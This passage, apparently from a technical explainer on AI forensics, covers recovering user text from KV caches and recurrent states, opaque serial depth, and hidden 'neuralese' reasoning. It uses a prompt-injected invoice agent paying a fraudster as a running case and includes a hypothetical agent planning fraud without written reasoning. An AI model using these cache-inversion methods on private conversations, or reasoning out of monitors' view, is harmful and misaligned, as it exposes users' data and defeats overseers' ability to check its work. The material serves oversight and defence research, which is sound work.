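Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, examined a different kind of memory, the single vector that a model produces at the last token of its input. He tested transformers and masked mixers, which replace attention with fixed learned weights between positions. He froze each model and trained a decoder to rebuild the 512-token input from that vector.

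After ordinary training to predict the next token, the decoder placed 5.0% of tokens correctly for the transformer and 5.5% for the mixer, compared with 4.7% for untrained models. Two larger public models, with 600 million and about a billion parameters, reached 5.6% and 5.3%. When Badger instead trained the same mixer to rebuild its input, a fresh decoder recovered 77% of the tokens from its vector. The vector could therefore hold most of the text, but next-token training had not led the model to store it there.

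Badger's explanation is that predicting the next token usually depends on only a few earlier ones. This applies to recurrent models too, but his percentages don't, because a transformer keeps the earlier keys and values in its cache and doesn't need to store the text in its last vector. A recurrent model can use earlier text only through its state, so training rewards keeping whatever is useful there. This may be why Hossain and colleagues could rebuild about two-thirds of a 256-token passage from a Mamba state, although their score is also more lenient because it credits overlapping words as well as tokens in exactly the right place.

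Developers could train models to keep more of their input. Badger built models that compress each segment of 256 tokens into one vector and then work from those vectors, and trained some of them to copy their input as well as predict the next token. On a test in which the model reads 512 tokens and then predicts the same tokens one by one, the copy training raised accuracy from 43.7% to 86.1%. Such a model would score about 43.7% with no memory, because it sees the preceding tokens each time and can often guess the next one. Accuracy at ordinary next-token prediction fell only from 43.2% to 42.1%. In a harder version of the training and test, the model had to produce the text from the vectors alone and got 50.6% of the tokens right.

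Hossain and colleagues suggest adding a similar objective when training state-space models, and cite earlier work in which it improved the memory of older recurrent networks.

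## How readable a key-value cache is

The decoders that rebuilt text from Mamba states lost numbers and names most often. An investigator might recover them more reliably from a transformer's KV cache, which has a separate entry for every token. But the entries are vectors, and she has to work out which token each one came from. In Llama 3.1 8B, one token's entry in a single layer consists of 2,048 numbers.

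### Recovering text from the cache

A layer computes a token's key and value from its activation, the vector that represents the token at that point in the model. It multiplies the activation by two fixed weight matrices, and then rotates the key by an amount that depends on the token's position. Leaving out the rotation, which anyone can undo,

$$k_i = W_k\,x_i, \qquad v_i = W_v\,x_i$$

In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) reconstructed users' messages from the key-value cache. Operators rarely encrypt caches because encrypting many gigabytes would slow the service down, and the researchers wanted to show that this creates a privacy risk. Their attacker has the cache and the model's weights, as an investigator working with the operator would. They tested three methods on 1,000 samples from real chatbot conversations.

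Algebraic inversion multiplies a key or value by the inverse of the weight matrix that produced it, which recovers the activation. In the first layer, the activation is the token's embedding, the fixed vector the model stores for each vocabulary entry, so a lookup identifies the token. In deeper layers, the activation mixes in earlier tokens and no longer matches any vocabulary entry. Inversion also requires a square matrix, as in older models such as the original LLaMA. Newer models save memory with shorter keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B turns an activation of 4,096 numbers into a key of 1,024, so many activations would produce the same key.

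Candidate matching runs the model forwards instead. The attacker starts at the first position, tries a token in a separate copy of the model, and compares the resulting entry with the captured one. The token with the closest entry is the answer, and the search moves on to the next position:

$$\hat{x}_i = \arg\min_{t \in V} \big\lVert K_i - K_i(t \mid \hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_{i-1}) \big\rVert$$

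Because trying the whole vocabulary at each position would be slow, Luo and colleagues test the most likely tokens first, in batches of 256, and accept a token whose distance is more than three standard deviations below the batch average. On Llama 3.2 1B, restricting the search to the most likely eighth of the vocabulary kept 96.1% of the accuracy and cut the average time per layer from 5.06 to 2.17 seconds.

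After a wrong token, every later comparison starts from the wrong text. The three-deviation rule accepts about 0.13% of wrong candidates. If the right token is the 64th candidate tested, the chance of reaching it is 91.84%, and the chance of recovering 20 such tokens in a row is about 18%. The team eliminated most errors by running known texts through the model, measuring how far right and wrong candidates usually are from the true entry, and setting the threshold accordingly. An investigator with access to the model can do the same.

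The third method is to load the cache into the model and add the instruction "Repeat the previous content". This is the same test as restoring a recurrent state and asking about the delivery terms. The method needs the cache of every layer, whereas candidate matching works with any single layer's cache.

The table shows how closely the recovered text matched the original, based on shared word sequences. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Both score columns are for text recovered using only a cache from the middle of the model.

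| Model that produced the cache | Algebra, first layer | Matching, middle layer | Matching with tuned threshold, middle layer | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, attacked with the original's weights | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
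| LLaMA 2 7B, attacked with LLaMA 7B's weights | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With the right weights and a tuned threshold, someone can recover nearly all of the text from a single layer. The last two rows show how much this depends on the weights. Luo and colleagues call matching "highly effective" even against a model that has had further training, but while it reached 0.87 in the first layer with a tuned threshold, it reached only 0.12 in the middle layer. An operator who keeps caches as evidence would therefore also have to keep the exact version of the model.

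All seven models tested are pure transformers with at most eight billion parameters. In the hybrids Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, three recurrent layers come before the first attention layer, so no cache entry is computed directly from a token's embedding and the algebraic method does not work. Matching should still be possible, because a searcher who starts at the first token can compute the recurrent states along the way, but these experiments did not test it on a hybrid.

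Operators may also deliberately make their caches unreadable. Luo and colleagues propose KV-Cloak, which scrambles the entries with secret matrices and shuffles their order within each block. Their attacks recovered only noise from the protected caches, and the scrambling added less than 1% to response times in most cases. An investigator would need the operator's secret matrices as well as the model's weights to read a cache protected this way.

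### Why different texts leave different activations

Matching can only work if different tokens produce different entries. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved something close to this for activations. A function is injective if no two inputs give the same output. They consider the activation $r(s;\theta)$ that a transformer with weights $\theta$ produces at the last token of a text $s$, and argue as follows:

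1. Take two different texts $s$ and $s'$ and the squared distance between their activations, $h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$. A transformer consists of very smooth operations, so $h$ is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere, or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper.
2. It is not zero everywhere. One can choose weights that make the last token attend almost entirely to the first position where the texts differ, and the two activations then differ.
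3. Training starts from random weights, and the chance that they fall exactly on a set without volume is zero. The number of texts up to the maximum length is finite, so this holds for all pairs at once.
4. A step of gradient descent cannot squeeze a region with volume onto a set without volume. Training therefore does not create a collision, a pair of different texts with the same activation.

The team also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token activations of every pair among 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages and code, about five billion pairs, and found no matches. The threshold for a match was a distance of one millionth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten texts that were hardest to tell apart, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared more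 than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no matches.

Their algorithm, SipIt, uses this to rebuild a text. Like candidate matching, it works from left to right and accepts the token that reproduces the observed activation, but it uses gradients to choose which token to try next. It recovered all 100 texts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. On Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered 50 texts of ten tokens without error, taking 549 seconds each. At that rate per token, a single GPU would need about a month to recover the 45,000 tokens that the invoice agent had read before the payment.

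SipIt needs the activation at every position, and this requirement matters more than the theorem. With all of these activations, it can search for one token at a time, so a text of $T$ tokens takes at most $T \times |V|$ tries, or about a million for 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary. Someone who has only the last activation can check a complete guess but cannot build it up token by token, and there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovery from a single activation to future work.

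In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (May 2026) trained networks to rebuild 32-token texts from GPT-2 Small's activations. A network given the activation at every position rebuilt 94% of the texts exactly. A similar network given only the last activation rebuilt none exactly and got 7.8% of the tokens right. A recurrent layer's state resembles the last activation in this respect, because the layer keeps only its newest state. Injectivity over real numbers may not distinguish a key-value cache from recurrent memory, since many recurrent updates are smooth too, and a write strength strictly between zero and one never completely erases an old value.

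Badger draws the same distinction in general terms. On any dataset researchers use, different inputs almost certainly give different outputs, so in that sense every language model is invertible. He proposes calling a model invertible only if someone can find and compute its inverse.

### Finite precision and cost

The theorem treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited digits. Computers round them, so the counting proof for recurrent states also applies to a transformer's last activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, that activation has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at the usual precision, and a token carries up to 17 bits. Some different texts longer than about 3,900 tokens must therefore end in the same activation. Five billion comparisons would not find such a pair, because the possible activations vastly outnumber the comparisons. The limit does not apply to the whole KV cache,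 which grows with every token.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the theorem extends from activations to the model's next-token probabilities, with the same caveat about precision. It also points to experiments in which networks learned to recover much of a prompt from these probabilities alone.

Operators often round numbers more coarsely than the model's normal precision to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded only the weights, which left the closest pairs of texts farther apart than before. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the activations themselves, using texts from a pool of 100,000. No pairs collided at 16 or 8 bits, but at 4 bits 1,713 pairs collided in Llama 3.1 8B, mostly in the deeper layers. This test may overstate the damage because it scaled each layer by its largest number,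 which left most numbers only a few of the 16 possible levels. Bell scaled each number separately and found that the typical gap between the right token and the closest wrong one barely shrank, if at all, between 16 and 4 bits. The two results are compatible, because the closest pairs can collide even when the typical gap barely changes.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) gives a better idea of the errors to expect. Its method adjusts an artificial embedding until it reproduces the activation, then looks for the nearest real token. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts from GPT-2 Small exactly with one setting, and 97.5% when it ran longer and tried more candidates. When both methods were run on the same 100 texts, the more accurate version took 30.6 seconds per token, while SipIt took 0.65 and made no errors.

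Most failures involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were recovered almost perfectly, the opposite of the result for the Mamba states. In the invoice case, the fraudster's account number would be among the easiest things to read from a transformer's activations.

Słowikowski and Majewski can also detect a wrong recovery without the original text. After choosing a token, they run it through the model and measure how far the result is from the observed activation. Correct recoveries leave a total mismatch of around $10^{-11}$, and a single wrong token raises it by about ten orders of magnitude by the end of the text. The investigator could present the recovered text with a check that anyone with the weights can repeat. The decoders for Mamba states produced plausible wrong numbers with no such warning.

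Their experiments, like Bell's, cover only short texts and test activations rather than KV caches, so the results of Luo and colleagues are more direct evidence about caches. Bell's work does suggest that adding noise alone can't easily hide the text while keeping the activation useful. None of the 1,536 kinds and strengths of random noise tested both left the model's top prediction unchanged at least half the time and limited an attacker trying to pick the right text from a list to a success rate of at most half.

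### An entry does not show that the model used it

Even if the investigator recovers the planted line from the cache at the moment of the payment, she still has to find out whether it mattered. She might look at the attention weights, but a small example shows why they can mislead. Let a head have two entries to choose from, one for the document's heading and one for the planted line, with values $(0,3)$ and $(5,0)$ and attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Let the first number of the head's output be the score for paying the fraudster. The output is

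$$0.9 \times (0,3) + 0.1 \times (5,0) = (0.5,\ 2.7)$$

| Entry | Attention weight | What it adds to the score | Change in the score if she deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | 0.9 | 0 | +4.5 |
| Planted line | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The heading has nine times the planted line's weight but adds nothing to the score. Deleting the heading would still change the score far more than deleting the planted line, because the weights must sum to one and the planted line would then get all the weight. So even in a single head, the weight, the contribution and the effect of a deletion are three different quantities, and a real model combines thousands of heads over many layers.

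The planted line could also have caused the payment even if it received no attention weight when the agent paid. If the agent copied the new account number into its notes at token 42,000, it may have read the number from the notes instead.

Deleting the line's entries from the cache does not remove the line's influence either, because the model computed the later entries with the line in context. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the activation at every later token almost surely differs from what it would have been without the line. Only the first layer's entries stay the same, because each depends on a single token and its position.

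An agent often writes reasoning tokens before it answers or acts, and these have cache entries like any others. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that these tokens are the model's working state and do not explain what it computed. They compare the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can only read a whiteboard and add one word to it in each interval. That person would write down what they need to continue, perhaps in private shorthand, and leave out most of the thinking in between.

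Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number follows from the earlier ones. It writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42. The program needs all five earlier numbers to compute 42, but the list does not show the rule it uses. Another program could add ten to everything it writes and subtract ten from everything it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52 and work just as well, but a reader who took these numbers at face value would be wrong about each of them.

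A transformer can recompute its cache from the tokens, so anyone who recovers the tokens can recover everything that carried over from one step to the next. The tokens don't record the computation within each step, which is where the model chose what account to give.

The shifted numbers show that a model could write in such a code, but not how often models do. Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which the written reasoning left out factors that had changed the answer, and others in which models reached correct answers after irrelevant reasoning. If the agent's reasoning includes "new bank details confirmed in the contract", the investigator can treat it as a lead. She can test it by changing that sentence and letting the agent continue, since according to Levy and colleagues a change to the state changes what follows.

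### How transformers lose the record too

Some methods, such as TokenGate, save memory by deleting the cache entries of tokens that seem unimportant. Luo and colleagues argue that these deletions break candidate matching, because the remaining entries no longer correspond to a complete text, but that asking the model still recovers the gist. In principle, a searcher could sometimes recover the missing text exactly. If one token is missing, the next token's first-layer entry still identifies that next token, while its deeper entries also depend on the missing one. The searcher could try each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary in the gap and see which reproduces the deeper entries. Two adjacent missing tokens already give about 16 billion combinations, and a missing line of 20 tokens gives far too many to search.

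Even then, if she finds a suspicious delivery note among the supplier's e-mails, she can test whether it was in the original text by running the model over the text with the note in place and comparing the result with the surviving cache entries. This works only if the missing tokens changed those entries by more than the rounding error, and deletion methods are designed to remove tokens that later ones hardly use.

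Replacing the context with a summary removes far more. At 300,000 tokens, where Moonshot's software compacted Kimi K3's context in the web research tests, the cache takes up about 8 GB. Suppose that each summary is 3,000 tokens long. The summary has room for about 52,000 bits, while 300,000 tokens can carry 5.2 million. Many different histories must then lead to the same summary, just as they can lead to the same recurrent state. Writing $X_j$ for the text that the agent reads between two compactions, the process even has the form of a recurrent update:

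$$S_{j+1} = f(S_j,\, X_{j+1})$$

A transformer with compaction is thus a recurrent model at the scale of whole documents, and its state is a text summary. K3's recurrent layers can hold about 67,000 times as many bits as that summary. An agent that reads a million tokens under these settings compacts its context three times, so anything it still has from the first 300,000 tokens has passed through three summaries. If the software restarts the model from each summary, a hybrid's recurrent state also loses the earlier text.

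A summary has the considerable advantage that an investigator can read it without weights, a lens or a decoder. It also contains everything the model could still use from the summarised part of the context. If the fraudster's account number is not in the summary, nor in anything the agent read afterwards, the agent did not have it. No tool for recurrent states allows that conclusion, because a lens or a decoder can miss information that the state contains.

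A readable summary is still weak evidence of what the agent read, because the model wrote it. If it contains the sentence "Supplier's payments now go to account B", the investigator cannot tell from that sentence whether the instruction came from a genuine notice, a planted line or a misreading. The summary may also make the instruction more persuasive, because text from a stranger now appears among the agent's own notes. The warning of Levy and colleagues also applies, because a summary is a message from the model to itself, and the model may not use its sentences as a reader would expect.

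An auditor can read the summary only if someone saved it. At four bytes per token, the summary would take 12 KB to log, and the text it replaced would take 1.2 MB.

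## Whether recurrent memory lets a model reason without leaving text

A complete token log contains the input and also what the model wrote for itself before it acted. If the invoice agent spent a long time working out whether to trust the new bank details, an investigator can hope to find that work in its written reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought. Levy and colleagues gave reasons not to take such text at face value. But she can at least expect a long chain of reasoning in a transformer to have left some text, because of the way information moves through the layers. Recurrent memory weakens that expectation, and researchers disagree about how much.

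### Why a transformer has to write down long chains of steps

Suppose a model has to apply 500 operations to a number, and each operation needs the result of the one before. A transformer with 90 layers runs its layers in order, each working on the output of the layer below. If each layer could carry out one operation, the model would still have 410 operations left after the top layer. To continue, it would have to bring the intermediate result back to the bottom layer.

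A transformer's KV cache cannot carry information from higher layers back to lower ones. Attention in layer 40 reads the keys and values that layer 40 computed for earlier tokens, and passes the result up to layer 41. A chain of computation therefore climbs at least one layer each time it moves to a new token, so reading more tokens cannot extend it beyond the number of layers. Only the emitted token returns to the first layer, as the next input. To continue the chain, the model has to write out its intermediate results and work from them.

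Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* says current frontier models have around 100 layers. It notes that developers introduced the written scratchpad to make models more capable, and that its readability to overseers was a by-product.

A recurrent layer passes its own state from one token to the next, so a chain of operations can continue at the next token without moving to a higher layer. In principle, one layer could carry out one operation per token and finish all 500 after 500 tokens, even if every token were a full stop.

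### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), three Google DeepMind researchers, made this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable step. To measure length, they treat a neural network as a circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on the longest path from an input to an output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. Depth is the time the computation would take with unlimited processors working in parallel.

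Many circuits compute the same function $f$, and the definition uses the shallowest:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C \text{ computes } f}\ \ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(P)$$

The circuit's size can grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit for any function.

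Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is infeasible, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate one as follows:

1. Mark the readable points in the computation, such as the input and output tokens.
2. Start from one of these points and trace the computation back through the operations that feed it.
3. Count 1 for an operation on one or two numbers and $\log_2 n$, rounded up, for a sum of $n$ numbers. Add the largest total among the operations that feed into it.
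4. Stop at the next readable point. The largest total from any starting point is the bound.

For the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with a billion parameters and 26 layers, they did this by hand. Looking up the input token adds 19. Each of the 22 layers that attend only to the last 512 tokens adds 169, and each of the four that attend to all $T$ tokens adds $151 + 2\log_2 T$. The final normalisation and output add 29:

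$$19 + 22 \times 169 + 4\,(151 + 2\log_2 T) + 29 = 4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

At the model's full context of 32,768 tokens, this gives a bound of 4,490. The bound for the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, 62 layers and a context of 128,000 tokens, is 11,662. Context length hardly affects the bound, since doubling it adds only 8 for the smallest model. The team also published a program that calculates such bounds automatically. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand-calculated ones, because it misses some ways of making the circuit shallower.

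They also worked out how the bound grows for other designs. Let $L$ be the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens and $D$ the length of the activation vectors. The last column of the table gives an example with $L = 100$, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $D = 4{,}096$, ignoring constant factors.

| Design | Growth of the bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes out its reasoning | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | 3,200 |
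| Recurrent layers instead of attention | $(L + T)\log D$ | 12 million |
| Transformer that feeds back a vector instead of a token for $R$ reasoning steps | $L R(\log T + \log D)$ | 3.2 million for 1,000 steps |
| Unreadable memory that persists between conversations | no bound from $L$, $T$ and $D$ | |

In the recurrent case, a path can climb at most $L$ layers and cross at most $T$ tokens, and each step adds about $\log D$ to the depth. A persistent memory has no such limit, because the model can read an item, process it further, write the result back and do the same in the next conversation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that one could still bound the depth by counting every write to the memory, but they expect that bound to be too high to be reassuring.

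Depth matters for oversight if some tasks need it. Complexity theorists widely believe that shallow circuits can't solve some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, even if the circuits perform many operations in parallel. One such problem is a standard form of planning in which each action has uncertain consequences that affect later choices.

### Why linear updates stay shallow

On these growth rates, a Mamba model reading a million tokens would have thousands of times the opaque depth of a transformer. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2026) rates Mamba only moderately deeper. The paper uses nearly the same definition, but accounts for the much shallower circuit that a linear update allows, compared with the one that runs token by token.

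Take a state that consists of one number, with the update $s_t = a_t s_{t-1} + b_t$. Substituting one step into the next gives

$$s_{t+1} = a_{t+1}a_t\, s_{t-1} + a_{t+1}b_t + b_{t+1}$$

This has the same form as a single update, with the multiplier $a_{t+1}a_t$ and the added term $a_{t+1}b_t + b_{t+1}$. A circuit can therefore merge two updates into one before it knows the state they will act on. Take the four updates

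$$s \to 0.5s + 1, \quad s \to 0.5s + 2, \quad s \to 0.5s + 4, \quad s \to 0.5s + 2$$

The first pair merges into $0.25s + 2.5$ and the second into $0.25s + 4$, and a circuit can compute both at the same time. Merging these two gives $0.0625s + 4.625$. Starting from 8, the merged update gives 5.125, the same result as the four separate steps. Eight updates take three rounds of merging, and a million take 20.

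The circuit needs all the multipliers and added terms in advance. In Mamba and DeltaNet they depend on the layer's input, not its state, so in the first layer they follow directly from the tokens. Every token is readable, including those the model wrote, so the circuit can take them all as inputs. It can then use the first layer's outputs to do the same in the second layer, and so on. The depth therefore grows with the number of layers times roughly $\log T$, much as it does for attention.

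Gated DeltaNet has a matrix for its state, but the update is still linear:

$$M_t = M_{t-1}A_t + B_t, \qquad A_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top), \qquad B_t = \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

Merging two of these updates means multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices, which takes a depth of about nine. Twenty rounds of merging therefore take a depth of about 180 for a full context in Kimi K3, compared with about 40 for Mamba, which updates each number separately, and more than a million for a circuit that goes token by token. Sheffield and colleagues allow at most $10^{26}$ operations. The merging would need only about $3 \times 10^{22}$, even if the circuit built a separate tree for every token in each of Kimi K3's 6,624 recurrent heads.

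The two results are compatible because both are upper bounds, derived from different circuits. The bound of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers any recurrent layer, including those whose updates nobody knows how to merge. Sheffield and colleagues show that linear layers have a shallower circuit. Their count also treats the merged updates as equivalent to the original ones, although rounding makes their results differ slightly.

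Non-linear updates do not merge in this way. Under the rule $s \to s^2 + b_t$ with $b_t = 1$, two steps give $s^4 + 2s^2 + 2$, and the highest power doubles with each further step, exceeding a million after 20 steps. A run of linear updates always reduces to one multiplier and one added term. For a very small state, a circuit could avoid this growth by tabulating what each update does to every possible value, as one could for the 27 memory values of the small controllers described earlier. For a state of several hundred megabytes, the table would exceed any realistic size limit.

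The same property determines how fast developers can train a model. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 essay from the research group Aether, developers cannot train on a text's tokens in parallel if each position needs a non-linear transformation of the previous hidden state. So far, then, the recurrent layers fast enough to train at scale have also had moderate opaque depth. But Chung and colleagues found that simple non-linear networks kept track of shuffled objects for far longer than linear ones, so developers have some reason to want layers with more opaque depth.

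### What counts as a readable step

Opaque depth depends on which steps count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user but suggest two methods. The user can test whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a step alone, or consider what training optimised the step to do. For example, text from a model trained mainly to imitate human writing should mean roughly what a human would mean by it.

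Sheffield and colleagues turn the second idea into a rule companies can apply before training begins. A step counts if the model learned to produce human-understandable output there during pre-training, still produces only the tokens it learned then, and has not been changed to treat those tokens as another kind of data. The rule excludes COCONUT, an experimental Meta design that feeds the model's final activations back into its first layer instead of writing a token. A thousand such steps would be a thousand times as deep as a single pass.

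Under this rule, summarizing the context, keeping notes in a file and sending messages between agents add no depth if they are done in text. If agents exchange unreadable vectors instead, the longest chain of exchanges determines the depth of the whole group. A model's depth stays the same even if its reasoning drifts into gibberish during later training, because a company could not have predicted the drift from the design.

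The Redwood team calculates a depth of 1,954 for the smallest version of Gemma 3, less than half of what Brown-Cohen and colleagues found. Much of the difference comes from the Redwood team's more powerful basic operations, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. A depth figure therefore means little unless the method is also given. Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting the depth of models with secret architectures as a multiple of a public model's depth.

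### Designs that are much deeper

Test-time training with a deeper memory network has no such shortcut, because its updates, unlike the delta rule's, are not linear in the weights and so do not merge.

Sheffield and colleagues worry more that an update can carry information from the model's last layer back to its first, the route that a transformer lacks. To compute a gradient, software works backwards from the model's output to its lowest layers, and the update then changes the weights there. They write that someone could in principle choose weights that make the gradient carry everything in the last layer's activations back in usable form, and that it seems hard to rule out that a given scheme ends up doing something similar. They therefore count each update during a conversation as part of one long unreadable chain. They don't count training that a company runs between conversations, because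 they regard it as separate from the model's reasoning.

Sheffield and colleagues are "reasonably happy" with this classification but see room for debate. The simplest form of test-time training, called dynamic evaluation, trains the model only to predict the text it is reading. Gradients stop at each weight update, so training never rewards an update for being useful to later reasoning. They accept that another definition might exempt this form, and they find most test-time training much less worrying than COCONUT.

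The meta-learned form would not be exempt. Its outer round of training tracks how each update affects later predictions and adjusts the model to make its updates more useful. This directly rewards the model for recording its thinking in its weights for later use. The result could come close to COCONUT with a limited number of loops, although how close depends on how often the model updates its weights.

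Opaque memory banks, which store activations and feed them into later conversations, also create a deep chain. If each of 50 conversations with the smallest Gemma 3 model processed the activations stored by the previous one, the chain would reach 50 times 4,490, or about 224,000. Sheffield and colleagues consider a loop that runs once per conversation somewhat less worrying than one that runs at every step, and discuss a version of the definition that ignores loops taking a day or a week. A service that carries fast weights from one conversation to the next would be hard to classify, because the weights could count as a memory bank or as training between conversations.

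Kimi K3 falls between these designs and ordinary transformers. Its depth per layer is significantly higher than that of standard models, which Sheffield and colleagues call "somewhat concerning", though probably less so than the same depth from extra layers. Their method also gives a high depth for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another large Chinese model, but they consider that a flaw in the measure. Each of that model's 61 layers runs two long normalisation routines that add 100 apiece, for a total of 12,200. Each routine works on 16 numbers and has no trained parameters, so it can't reason. Merging linear updates is also fixed arithmetic, with no trained step between merges, which may be why K3's extra depth worries Sheffield and colleagues less than extra layers would.

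### Loops within a single token

The public argument about hidden reasoning in September 2026 was about looped transformers, which use a different kind of recurrence. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it emits a token. It has an ordinary KV cache and no fixed-size state, so it loses no more of its input than other transformers do. Running the layers $k$ times makes the computation $k$ times as deep as one pass, but that computation still ends at the next token.

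Sharing the cache between loops removes that limit. Suppose a model runs four loops per token and, to save memory, keeps only the keys and values from the last loop. At the next token, the first loop reads what the fourth loop wrote, so information passes from the end of one token's computation to the start of the next without going through the text. This can happen at every token, so after 10,000 tokens the longest chain has 40,000 loops. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate this design as very substantially deeper, with a depth that grows in proportion to the number of tokens. No linear shortcut applies, because each loop runs all the non-linear layers. A KV cache with one entry per token can therefore be a good record of the input and still carry long reasoning that never appears in the text.

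According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay published the day after that report, identifies the reported design as a looped transformer. It quotes OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's reply that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

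Greenblatt objected that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low for now and could raise it later. The essay's best guess is three or four loops. It adds that the largest published looped model uses only two, which may mean that many loops are not worthwhile at scale. Pachocki's statement does not explain how Astra's cache works. If Astra's loops shared a cache, a small number of loops per token would not limit the depth of computation over a long run.

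### Will developers adopt hidden reasoning?

People who expect developers to move to hidden reasoning, or "neuralese", point out that a token carries about 17 bits while the activation behind it holds thousands of numbers, so writing out each step discards most of what the model has computed. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adds that recurrence mainly slows pre-training, and that companies now use far more of their computation for later training, where the slowdown matters less. A model that can reason both ways can also do anything that a model limited to text can. The arguments against a transition are that nearly all the available training data are in natural language, non-linear recurrence slows training, deeper models take longer to process each example, and companies and customers use readable reasoning to find faults and detect misuse. When the essay appeared, no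 design with hidden reasoning had worked at large scale despite years of research. The essay reaches no firm conclusion, though it gives transformers a slightly higher chance of lasting than two prediction markets did at the time.

### Room for hidden reasoning and its use

A high bound doesn't rule out long hidden reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model does any. The model may have a shallower circuit that nobody has found, or it may have the depth but never have learned to use it. Some long tasks also don't need depth. The cup swaps that Chung and colleagues used can be merged like linear updates, with two swaps becoming one rearrangement, so a shallow circuit could track thousands of them.

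Even a low bound leaves room for hidden steps. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, asked experts on circuit complexity about such bounds, and the essay on Astra quotes his summary of their view that a bound has to be very low to rule out much. It also cites an estimate, from experiments on models answering without written reasoning, that 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks they could complete. According to the essay, several confounders affected those experiments, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

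Depth alone can't show how much a model reasons without leaving text, so actual models have to be tested. Sheffield and colleagues report that Astra's written reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of OpenAI's earlier models. They say the cause is unclear but think greater depth could have contributed. Redwood Research wants companies to publish their findings on such questions, with trade secrets removed, and to have outsiders review the evidence about every six months, including for internal prototypes near the frontier.

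The payment to the fraudster probably needed very little depth. An agent that reads "send all future payments to account B" and later pays account B has looked up one fact, which any of these models could do within a single token. So the investigator might find nothing about the new account in the agent's reasoning, whatever the architecture. The absence of text would mean more if she suspected that the agent had planned the fraud itself over many steps, for instance by choosing a supplier unlikely to complain and timing the payment to avoid a review. An ordinary transformer or a hybrid like Kimi K3 would probably have had to write down parts of that plan, but an agent with meta-learned fast weights or a cache shared between loops could have worked it out without writing any of it.

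## Rebuilding a past state from logs and checkpoints

If an agent worked something out without writing it down, the investigator has to examine its internal state from that time, which the server has usually overwritten by then. She can recover the state by replay, running the same model over the token log up to the moment she wants. Replay requires more than the token log, and a second run rarely produces exactly the same numbers.

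### The procedure

1. Collect the complete log described earlier, including the images and a note of each time the software shortened the context. It also has to show every point at which the software reset the memory.
2. Load the exact weights, with the same software versions and number formats. The weights of the largest Qwen3.5 take about 800 GB at two bytes per parameter, but one copy serves every log from that version.
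3. Start from an empty memory or a saved state, and feed in the logged tokens. Wherever the model originally wrote a token, discard its new prediction and feed in the logged one.
4. Stop at the chosen token and save the memory.
5. To test a suspect passage, return to the state just before it and continue without it.

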